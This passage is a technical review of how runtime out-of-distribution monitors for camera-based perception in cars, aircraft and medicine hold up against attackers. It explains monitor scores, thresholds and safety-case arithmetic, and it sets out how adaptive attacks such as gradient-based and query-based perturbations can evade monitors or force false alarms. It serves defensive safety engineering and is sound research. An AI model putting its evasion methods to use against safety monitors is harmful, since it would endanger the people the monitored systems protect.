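# Adversarial Robustness of Runtime Out-of-Distribution Monitors in Safety-Critical Perception

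## What runtime out-of-distribution monitors do and what an attacker can change

A runtime out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor runs alongside a neural network and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the network's training data. Engineers pair these monitors with perception networks, which turn camera images or medical scans into statements like "pedestrian ahead", because these networks return an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in their training data. A monitor's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps working when someone chooses or alters the input to defeat it. This is separate from how well it copes with fog or a new camera, where nobody is trying to defeat it.

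*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that a research project built in a driving simulator. When radar finds an object on a collision course, a camera network decides whether it is a pedestrian, and if it is, the car brakes at full power. SMIRK is meant to brake only for pedestrians, and its design assumes that another system handles large animals. The network may still mistake an animal for a pedestrian, an error the developers call "braking for ghosts". A monitor running alongside the network is meant to catch this error. It compresses the camera image, rebuilds it, measures how far the rebuilt image differs from the original, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large.

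City driving has the same problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with a fixed list of classes that does not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network has no correct label for the dog's pixels.

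### Where a monitor attaches

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that the true answer is not available while the car is moving. A monitor therefore has to judge from indirect signs whether the network is right. It also has to be quick, because the car keeps travelling between the first missed object and the alarm.

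*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they use the network's input, internal activations or output. Input monitors run before or alongside the network. SMIRK's monitor is one example. A much simpler one, built for runway images in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), computes brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. Input monitors detect gross anomalies well and subtle ones less well. Activation monitors use the numbers computed by the network's hidden layers, which carry more information about why the network is going wrong but often take more computation to monitor. Output monitors are easy to add because they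 need no access to the inside of the network, but they inherit its tendency to be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

Dario and colleagues would reserve the term "OOD monitor" for monitors that read only the input. They argue that an unusual activation pattern may come from an unusual image or from a network mishandling an ordinary one, and that the monitor cannot distinguish the two. This is a fair point, but most of the literature, including the papers behind most of the scores below, uses the term more broadly.

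### Five monitor scores

A monitor of this type, wherever it attaches, computes a single monitor score $s(x)$ for an input $x$ and raises an alarm when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar input, though several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

The simplest of the five uses the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw number for each class $c$, the logit $f_c(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The maximum softmax probability score is

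$$s(x) = 1 - \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

so an input counts as unfamiliar when the network is unsure of its favourite class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it and gave the warning that goes with it: their handwritten-digit classifier assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%. Cheng and colleagues showed a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it was at least 95% sure of its digit on about 4,000 of them. The score is still useful because unfamiliar inputs *tend* to get lower confidence than familiar ones, even when both get a lot.

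The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps something that softmax throws away. With its temperature parameter at 1 it is

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)},$$

which is high when all the logits are small. Take a three-class network with logits (10, 0, 0) for one image and (5, −5, −5) for another. Softmax gives the top class 99.99% both times, because only the differences between logits matter to it. The energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues found a real pair like this, with confidences of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, and energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The effect is why later comparisons, such as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) on images of plant disease, treat energy as a drop-in replacement that needs no retraining.

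Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went inside the network instead. Write $h(x)$ for the activations of a late layer, $\mu_c$ for their average over training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for their shared covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis score is

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c),$$

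the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of how much the activations normally vary in that direction. The covariance does real work here. If two neurons always rise and fall together in training, an input that sends one up and the other down is strange, even though each value on its own is ordinary.

An autoencoder is a second network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of an image with $n$ pixel values, the reconstruction error is

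$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

The autoencoder has practice only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. This is SMIRK's score.

The last score comes from researchers in formal verification, among them Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*. For each neuron $i$ the designer records the smallest and largest activation over the whole training set, adds a small margin, and gets a range $[m_i, M_i]$. Then

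$$s(x) = \text{the number of neurons } i \text{ with } h_i(x) \notin [m_i, M_i],$$

a count of the neurons doing something they never did in training. The plain version raises an alarm at a count of one; some later versions tolerate a few. All the ranges together form a box, and the pair of neurons that normally rise and fall together shows its weakness, since a strange combination of ordinary values lies inside the box. One remedy is to cluster the training data and draw a smaller box around each cluster. The box does come with a guarantee of sorts: no training image can set off the alarm. New images from the same road have no such guarantee.

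### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that raise an alarm. The miss rate is the share of inputs needing an alarm that do not raise one. Both depend on $t$.

Two monitors, A and B, both give twenty acceptable images the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Monitor A gives eight of ten unfamiliar images a score of 25 and the other two a score of 0.5. Monitor B gives all ten a score of 16.5.

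| Threshold | False alarm rate (both) | Miss rate, monitor A | Miss rate, monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 19$ | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| $t = 16$ | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

Papers often summarise a monitor's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the false alarm rate across all values of $t$. The AUROC equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random acceptable one. In the example there are 200 such pairs, and the unfamiliar image scores higher in 160 of them under either monitor. Both monitors therefore have an AUROC of 80%, even though one is decent at the stricter threshold and the other is useless there.

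Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended the AUROC precisely because it avoids having to choose a threshold, which is reasonable when comparing research methods. A car, however, runs at one threshold. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 89.88%, which sounds good, yet at a 5% false alarm rate it caught only 32.47% of the house numbers. Liu and colleagues ran the same score on the same two datasets with a different network. The AUROC was two points higher, at 91.89%, and the miss rate was 48.49%, some nineteen points lower. Their energy score then did slightly *worse* on AUROC (90.96%) while missing fewer, 35.59%. (Their tables print this figure as "FPR95", since they count familiar inputs as the positives.)

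A designer normally sets $t$ on familiar data, as Liu and colleagues did, and so chooses the false alarm rate. Testers then measure the miss rate on whichever unfamiliar inputs they have collected. The result differs between images of house numbers and photographs of textures, for example, and an attacker can supply an input that was in neither collection.

### Operational design domains and assurance cases

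Safety engineers usually start from the operational design domain (ODD) when deciding which inputs should raise an alarm. The ODD is the stated set of conditions under which a system should work, such as road type, weather and time of day. The idea began in automated driving, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, has since applied it to individual learned components.

The ODD matters because safety claims are conditional on it. Engineers make those claims in an assurance case, also called a safety case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments, which concludes that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's assurance case, for one learned component in a simulated car, has 34 artefacts. Since the case has to stay valid after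 deployment, a monitor that detects when the car has left its ODD is attractive evidence.

"Outside the ODD" and "out of distribution" mean different things. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. For a car meant for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, so the car must handle it, but the network may never have learned it because it hardly appears in the training images. An input can also be outside the ODD but in distribution. Dario and colleagues checked a public training set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against an ODD for landing and found only 7,868 inside, about 64%. They removed the other 4,344 before training. Had they kept them, the network would have learned from images taken from positions where the system isn't meant to operate, and an OOD monitor would have treated those positions as familiar.

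In practice the distinction is often unclear, because many projects never write the ODD down in full. Cheng and colleagues note that it often exists only implicitly, in the collected data. Neither term covers whether the network's answer is right. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors, and they would rather judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. A quoted miss rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether a "miss" was an input outside the ODD, an input unlike the training data, or an error by the network.

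### What an attacker knows, changes and wants

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives security a low priority because security falls outside the scope of SOTIF, the automotive standard the project followed, which covers hazards from a system's own functional limits. This division of labour is normal, but it means the assurance case does not cover attackers who choose the input.

Attackers differ in what they know. An attacker with full knowledge has the network's weights, the formula for the score and the threshold. Another can only submit inputs and observe the response, which might be a warning light or a car slowing down. An attacker who knows nothing about the system builds the attack on a substitute network and hopes that it also works on the real one. An attacker may also know more about the network than about the monitor, as when a company fine-tunes a public network and keeps its threshold private.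 An attacker could have full knowledge of SMIRK, whose model, code and training data are all public, though its developers insist that nobody should put it in a real vehicle.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. To make pixel changes too faint for a person to notice, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network. A visible patch printed and stuck on an object needs no such access, but it has to work from many angles and in changing light. An attacker may also alter the scene itself. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road so that a network mistakes them for lane markings. In medicine, the obvious target is the stored file, since a scan may sit in an archive before a network processes it.

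An attacker can have two goals against the monitor: evasion, which lowers $s(x)$ to $t$ or below for an input that should raise an alarm, and a forced alarm, which raises $s(x)$ above $t$ for an acceptable input. Which is worse depends on the fallback, which is what the system does after an alarm. For example, if an alarm cancels emergency braking, a pattern on a pedestrian's coat that forces an alarm is as dangerous as any evasion.

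Small changes to an image can move these scores. Before scoring an image, Lee and colleagues' method shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the image look more familiar. This widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, and the share of house-number images caught at a 5% false alarm rate rose from 54.51% to 92.26%. An attacker with full knowledge can compute the same direction.

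Attacks then fall into four cells, according to where the attacker starts and what the attack takes into account.

| | Aimed at the network alone | Aimed at the network and the monitor together |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a familiar input | **Cell A.** A stop sign with alterations that make the network misread it. What the monitor does is left to chance. | **Cell B.** The same misread sign, with alterations that also keep the score below the threshold. |
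| Starts from an unfamiliar input | **Cell C.** An unknown object with alterations that make the network confident of a wrong answer. What the monitor does is left to chance. | **Cell D.** The same unknown object and wrong answer, with a score below the threshold as well. |

Attacks in cells B and D are *adaptive*, meaning that the attacker designs them with the monitor in mind. Forced alarms belong in cell B because they start from an acceptable input and target the monitor, even if the network's output never changes. Tests on images of house numbers or fog belong in no cell because nobody chose those inputs to defeat the network or the monitor.

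The usual definitions cover only the top row, where the attacker starts from familiar data. Ferreira and colleagues define an adversarial input as an intentional modification of *in-distribution* data, and Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks as a source of errors on familiar data. Neither covers an attack that starts from an unfamiliar object, which is the situation the monitor exists to handle. Within the top row, the easier column gets most of the attention. Lee and colleagues report catching 95.8% of the images from one strong attack at a 5% false alarm rate, but the four attack methods they name are all designed to fool a classifier, so this result belongs in cell A. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to fool generic monitors. Of the sixteen monitors that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate, only four capture adversarial inputs.

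How much the columns differ depends on the score. With maximum softmax probability, they barely differ in the bottom row. An attack that drives the network to 99.9% confidence in a wrong class also lowers the monitor's score, so an attacker may evade the monitor without knowing it exists. Energy tends to move the same way, since it falls as the largest logit grows. The Mahalanobis, reconstruction and range scores depend on other quantities, and an attack on the network alone can easily leave them high. A monitor that catches such an attack has been tested only in cell A or C, and its miss rate in B or D is still unknown.

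## How a safety argument takes credit for a monitor

In a safety argument, a monitor works as a discount. The designer estimates how often the system will meet something unfamiliar, argues that the monitor will catch most of those cases, and counts only the rest towards the rate of dangerous failures. The claim is

$$\text{hazard rate} = r \times m \times d,$$

where $r$ is the rate of unfamiliar situations, $m$ is the monitor's miss rate, and $d$ is the chance that the network's output is dangerous when the monitor has raised no alarm.

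Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets an unfamiliar situation once in 10,000 hours, its monitor misses 5% of these situations, and half of the misses lead to a dangerous output. The hazard rate is then $10^{-4} \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, or one dangerous output in 400,000 hours. Without the monitor it would be one in 20,000 hours, so the monitor reduces the risk by a factor of 20.

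Suppose an attacker crafts the inputs and gets past the monitor 90% of the time. For those inputs $m$ is 0.9, so the monitor cuts the risk by a factor of only $1/0.9$, or about 1.1. The attacker aims for a dangerous output, so $d$ moves towards 1. The rate $r$ now depends on the attacker's motives and opportunities, which a test fleet can't sample the way it samples roads and weather. If attacks came a tenth as often as natural surprises, at $10^{-5}$ per hour, with $m = 0.9$ and $d = 1$, they would add $9 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour to the hazard rate, which is more than three times the rate in the original claim.

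*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) explains why engineers like to split the accident rate into how often hazards arise and how often the monitor fails to handle them. Estimating the two separately takes much less testing than measuring accidents directly, and the estimate of the monitor's failure rate seems to stay valid when developers retrain the network. The paper calls this solution "illusory" because the monitor's failure rate depends on which hazards the rest of the system leaves for it.

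The formula is sound as long as each number is conditional on the ones before it, but the numbers often come from different sources. A team may take $m$ from a benchmark of unfamiliar images and $d$ from a separate test of the network, and neither test necessarily resembles the inputs the system receives in use.

### The condition behind the average

The regulator EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, worked through the statistics in a joint project in 2020 and 2021. Their example was a camera system that spots other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, treat the network as a sensor that makes errors and put a limit on the average error:

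$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\big[\ell(f(x), \hat{f}(x))\big] < E_{\text{dev}} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true answer, $\hat{f}(x)$ is the network's answer and $\ell$ measures how far apart they are. $X$ is the distribution of inputs in operation, $E_{\text{dev}}$ is the error seen during development, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin for unseen data, which shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

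The margin $\varepsilon$ can be small. If a network's answers on 10,000 fresh test images are each scored right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.015 at 99% confidence. A network that got 1% of those images wrong should then have an error rate below about 2.5% in operation.

All this holds only if the development data and the operational inputs are both independent samples from $X$. The OOD detector is meant to check whether the operational inputs meet that condition. Cima and colleagues therefore regard it as an essential safety monitor that needs the same kind of statistical analysis as the network, though they don't accept a monitor as a general substitute for assurance of the network. Because the bound doesn't apply to out-of-distribution data, they also want developers to quantify the residual probability that such data goes undetected.

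A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and many statistical tests work poorly with that many dimensions. A detector can first reduce the image to a few numbers, such as brightness, contrast or an autoencoder's compressed code, and check their distribution. If that distribution is wrong, so is the distribution of the images, but the images may still be wrong when the numbers look right. A richer set of numbers makes this less likely under natural shifts. However, an attacker can search for such images by keeping the few numbers in their normal range and changing everything else.

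So what is the residual probability when there is an attacker? Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs that need an alarm. The miss rate is

$$m(Q) = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[s(x) \le t\big].$$

For natural shifts, $Q$ is hard to know, but there is a true mix of snow, dirty lenses and strange vehicles, and a fleet that drives for long enough will sample it. In an attack, the attacker chooses $Q$. If at least one input that needs an alarm scores $t$ or below, and the attacker can find and deliver it, the attacker can send it every time and make $m(Q)$ equal to 1. Sending only inputs that score above $t$ makes $m(Q)$ equal to 0, and mixing the two can give any value in between, all with the same network, monitor and threshold. $m(Q)$ under attack therefore can't be determined without specifying what the attacker can do, such as how far each pixel may change and how many attempts are possible.

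The bound on the network's error has the same weakness, even for familiar inputs. A network that is wrong on 1% of $X$ satisfies a limit of 2.5%, but an attacker who can recognise that 1% will send only those inputs. These may be ordinary images that no OOD monitor should flag.

### What a conformal threshold promises

Designers can be more rigorous about the threshold. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn almost any score into a decision with a known error rate, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a recipe for outlier detection. The designer scores $n$ acceptable inputs that played no part in training, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and sets $t$ to the score at position

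$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest false alarm rate the designer will accept. With 999 calibration scores and $\alpha = 5\%$, the position is $1000 \times 0.95 = 950$, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.

To prove this, we sort the score of a new acceptable input together with the 999 calibration scores, assuming no ties. If the new input is just like the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places. The monitor raises an alarm only if at least 950 calibration scores lie below the new one, which puts it in place 951 or higher. There are 50 such places, so the chance of a false alarm is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

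This argument assumes only that the 1,000 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It doesn't depend on the network, the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the monitor. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames generally aren't, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that a team with "unlucky" calibration data may have a higher rate for as long as they use it. With 999 calibration scores, about 95% of teams would have a true rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter method that keeps the rate at or below 5% for at least a chosen share of calibration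 sets, such as 95%, though it sometimes catches fewer outliers.

Passing the test above does not limit the monitor's miss rate. A monitor that ignored the image and drew its score at random would pass, with 5% false alarms, but would miss 95% of the inputs that needed an alarm. The miss rate depends entirely on whether unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones.

To guarantee a low miss rate, a designer has to calibrate on inputs that need an alarm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this for a driver warning system and a robot gripper, and they need only about $1/\epsilon$ examples to keep the miss rate below $\epsilon$. The proof mirrors the one for false alarms. The designer collects $N$ unsafe examples and sets the threshold just below their lowest score. A new unsafe case escapes only if it scores lower than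 all of them, which has a chance of $1/(N+1)$ if it is exchangeable with them. Nineteen examples are therefore enough for a 5% miss rate. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses 25 unsafe quadcopter flights, so the smallest miss rate it can enforce is 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

This guarantee is real and surprisingly easy to obtain, but it depends on the next unsafe case coming from the same distribution as the earlier ones. An attacker's input does not, because the attacker chose it for its low score. Adding attacked images to the calibration set would extend the guarantee to more attacks of the same kind, but an attacker who knows about the monitor has good reason to try a different kind.

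The guarantee on false alarms fails in the same way. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) derives this for classifiers of network traffic, where the guarantee is that a set of candidate labels will contain the true one. If $F_{\text{adv}}$ is the distribution function of the scores after an attack and $t$ is the score threshold, the set contains the true label for a fraction $F_{\text{adv}}(t)$ of inputs, which can fall to zero. The same calculation applies to a camera monitor when an attacker alters acceptable images to force alarms.

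For screening many inputs at once, as a hospital might with a night's worth of scans, the usual tool is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit still holds, on average, with conformal methods. However, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) argues that it can also fail when an adversary perturbs the data.

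### When the network and the monitor fail together

The twentyfold reduction in the first example depends on the assumption that missed inputs are no more dangerous than the ones the monitor catches. Suppose that in fog the network gets 10% of images wrong and the monitor misses 10%. Both failures happen together on 1% of images if they are independent, but on 10% if they always fall on the same images. Testing the network and the monitor separately gives the same two error rates in either case.

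Under natural shift, it is plausible that the monitor and the network fail somewhat independently. There is little reason to expect a monitor that measures brightness to fail on the same images as a network that confuses bins with children. Independence is less plausible when the monitor reads the network's own activations or logits, since whatever distorts the network's output may also distort the monitor's.

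An attack removes the independence between the network's failures and the monitor's. An adaptive attacker looks for an image that produces both a dangerous wrong answer from the network and a monitor score of $t$ or below, so each success makes both fail at once. Multiplying their natural failure rates does not estimate how often this will happen. If the monitor uses maximum softmax probability, an attack on the network alone may be enough to cause both failures.

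Repeated frames raise the same problem. Whether a 5% miss rate matters when the system gets five frames to notice an object depends on how correlated the misses are. If they are independent, the chance of five in a row is $0.05^5$, about 3 in 10 million. If the five frames succeed or fail together, the chance is still 5%. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated glitches, where changing a single pixel might restore the right answer, from errors in regions where training data is thin, which tend to come in runs. Tracking software that combines frames usually assumes uncorrelated errors, but a printed patch that works from many angles would cause a long run of correlated ones.

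Terrosi and colleagues showed in simulation how much damage dependence can do even without an attacker. They trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. Their monitor was an obstacle detector, not an OOD detector. It used laser range measurements and no machine learning, and it braked when a crash was imminent. Because it had its own sensor and method, it was about as separate from the network as a monitor can be.

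Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed every drive with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds before the crash, and counted the crashes it prevented. Two of the five versions make the point:

| Network and traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
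|---|---|---|---|
| Second version, normal traffic | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Fifth version, normal traffic | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Second version, twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Fifth version, twice the vehicles | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove better, but the car as a whole was slightly less safe with it in normal traffic and 18% worse in heavy traffic. Training had mostly removed the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing. A team that measured the monitor with the second version and assumed it would perform as well with the fifth would have underestimated the car's crash rate by 39%.

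These drivers crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that their numbers apply to any real car. They offer the result as proof that the effect exists, and conclude that developers need to test the whole system again after every change to the network. The effect came from an accidental change in the mix of hazards reaching the monitor, while the monitor itself stayed the same. An attacker can change that mix deliberately, and by much more.

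### Why a good OOD score can mislead

The formula at the start counts only unfamiliar situations. Networks also make mistakes in familiar ones, where an OOD monitor should not raise an alarm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how much these mistakes matter by assuming a perfect monitor.

The researchers used three standard small-image datasets as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained the familiar test images after a change in brightness, blurring or pixelation, and three contained images produced by standard attacks on the network. With two network designs, this gave 54 test scenarios. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector that rejected all of those and accepted everything else. They then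 counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

For new kinds of object, which the network can't classify correctly, the median share of the network's errors that the detector caught was below 93%. The rest were errors on familiar images. By construction, the detector also caught every altered or attacked image, but the share was lower still for these because the network gets some altered images right, so errors on familiar images make up more of the total.

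The 93% also depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and on a real road there would be far fewer. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and always leads to an error, while the network gets 1% of familiar images wrong. Out of 100,000 images, the network would make 100 errors on unfamiliar images and 999 on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the first 100, about 9% of the errors.

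The detector also rejects inputs that the network handles well. One network tested by Guérin and colleagues classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, 80.4% when the brightness was doubled, 55.2% when it was tripled and 37.9% when it was quadrupled. They ask where in this series an image becomes "out of distribution", and there is no obvious answer. If images at double brightness count as out of distribution, a perfect detector rejects about four images that the network classifies correctly for every one that the network misclassifies.

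OOD detection scores also don't reliably show which monitor to choose. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, including the Mahalanobis, energy and maximum softmax scores, and the ranking changed when they counted network errors caught instead of unfamiliar images caught. The range-based monitor *Outside the Box* clearly caught the largest share of network errors, but it had no such lead at catching unfamiliar images. Leaving out the training images that the network got wrong raised the share of errors caught by a simple version of this monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in how often its alarms were justified.

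A monitor can catch most perception errors and still fail to prevent many accidents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) reports 53 simulated runs of a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, with faults such as smoke, sun flare and dropped pixels in the camera image. The monitor checked the image's contrast and flagged pedestrians who appeared too suddenly, and the car stopped whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor caught about three quarters of the pedestrian detector's mistakes but prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut the time the car spent moving by 80%.

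In the same study, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor could reject sites it classified as unsafe. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard if only the rejected unsafe sites are counted, but about a third if the hazard is measured by where the drone came down. A mistaken rejection could leave no safe site on the list, and the drone would then stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was.

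## How crafted inputs get past the monitor

Researchers write an adaptive attack as a search problem. Starting from an image $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad s(x+\delta)\le t,\qquad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i,$$

where $f$ gives the network's answer. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255 lets each value move by up to four steps, which is hard to notice. An attacker with a printed patch has a different limit, since the patch can look like anything but covers only a small area. If the starting image shows an unfamiliar object, none of the network's labels is correct, so the attacker picks a class $c$ and requires $f(x+\delta)=c$ instead.

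The first two conditions are either met or not, so they don't tell the attacker whether a change is getting closer. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth substitute:

$$\ell(x+\delta,\,y)-\lambda\, s(x+\delta).$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's training loss, which grows as the network gives the true label less probability, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attack gives to the monitor. At $\lambda=0$ the attack ignores the monitor. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, used an objective of this form to attack a monitor of their own design. (An attacker who wants a forced alarm would maximise $s$ instead.)

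### What gradients add

The gradient of the objective shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value and how much a small change would affect the objective. An attacker who has the weights of the network and the monitor can compute the whole gradient with backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. This takes a few times as much compute as running the network and the monitor. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction of the gradient, trims any pixel change that exceeds $\varepsilon$, and repeats.

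An attacker without the model's weights can estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel value up and down and comparing the outputs. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, this would take about 1.6 million queries per step. Changing pixels in groups takes far fewer. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, used this method against a commercial content moderation service, seeing only its output probabilities, and got it to classify harmless images as objectionable. A monitor that reveals only whether its alarm is on provides much less information per query than a list of probabilities, and an attacker can't submit the same frame thousands of times to a moving car.

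*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) gives an idea of how much gradients matter in attacks on simulated robot arms run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One model completed 96.5% of its tasks on unaltered images. A single gradient step cut this to 83.5%, and ten smaller steps within the same limit cut it to 18.2%. An attack that used 100 queries and no gradients left it at 95.5%. Because 100 queries is a small budget, this suggests that attacking without gradients takes more queries, not that it fails.

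Attacks computed on a substitute model can also work. In the same study, single-step attacks computed on one robot model reduced a different model's success rate from 89.2% to 65.2%.

A score with no usable gradient usually doesn't stop these attacks, because the attacker can approximate one. For example, one part of Gursoy and Mansard's score is awkward to differentiate, so their attack treats that part as a constant while computing each gradient and updates it at every step.

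### Changes that leave the score fixed

There is a geometric reason to expect evasion to be possible. Suppose a monitor reduces each image to 64 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, $z = Ax$, and computes its score from $z$ alone. For a 512 × 512 colour image, with its 786,432 values, a change $\delta$ leaves all 64 numbers as they were whenever

$$A\delta = 0,$$

which is 64 equations in 786,432 unknowns. The solutions form a space with at least $786{,}432 - 64 = 786{,}368$ dimensions. If one of the 64 numbers is average brightness, for example, making one pixel brighter by four steps and another darker by four steps has no effect on it. It doesn't matter how clever the formula is that turns $z$ into a score, because $z$ hasn't changed.

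An attacker starting from a familiar image can take the direction that most misleads the network and subtract the part that would change $z$. If that direction is unrelated to the monitor's 64 numbers, the subtracted part accounts on average for about 64/786,432, or 0.008%, of the direction's squared length, so removing it barely weakens the attack.

An attacker starting from an unfamiliar image has to do more, because $z$ already triggers the alarm and the attacker has to move it. The large number of pixels makes this easier. Suppose one of the monitor's numbers is the sum of all the pixel values, half of them with a minus sign. Random noise of four steps per value typically moves this sum by about $4\sqrt{786{,}432}$, or 3,500, because most of the changes cancel. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change, they all add up, and the sum moves by about 3.1 million, or 887 times as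 far. A monitor can therefore pass every test with camera noise and still respond strongly to a deliberate change of the same size.

Most monitors use nonlinear features, such as the activations of a neural network. Near any one image, a smooth nonlinear function behaves almost like a matrix, so 64 features still leave at least 786,368 directions in which a very small change has almost no effect on them. These directions differ from image to image, so a long step in a straight line will start to alter the features. This is one reason attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Changes that keep the features fixed may also reach the limit $\varepsilon$ before the network makes a mistake. Counting dimensions proves that such changes exist, but it takes an experiment to find out whether one of them fools the network and a mathematical proof to rule that out.

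The argument also changes when the monitor reads all the activations from which the network computes its answer, because an input change that leaves those activations fixed also leaves the answer fixed. The attacker then has to change the activations so that the answer is wrong and the monitor's score is low. Such activations exist, since ordinary images of the wrong class produce them. The hard part is producing them with a perturbation within $\varepsilon$.

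### The weak point of each score

Maximum softmax probability and energy depend on the values of the logits, not on which class each value belongs to. If an attack turns the logits (10, 0, 0) into (0, 10, 0), the predicted class changes but both scores stay the same. In an example from Sehwag and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 0.99 on ordinary images, 0.53 on unfamiliar ones and 1.00 on unfamiliar ones that an attack had altered.

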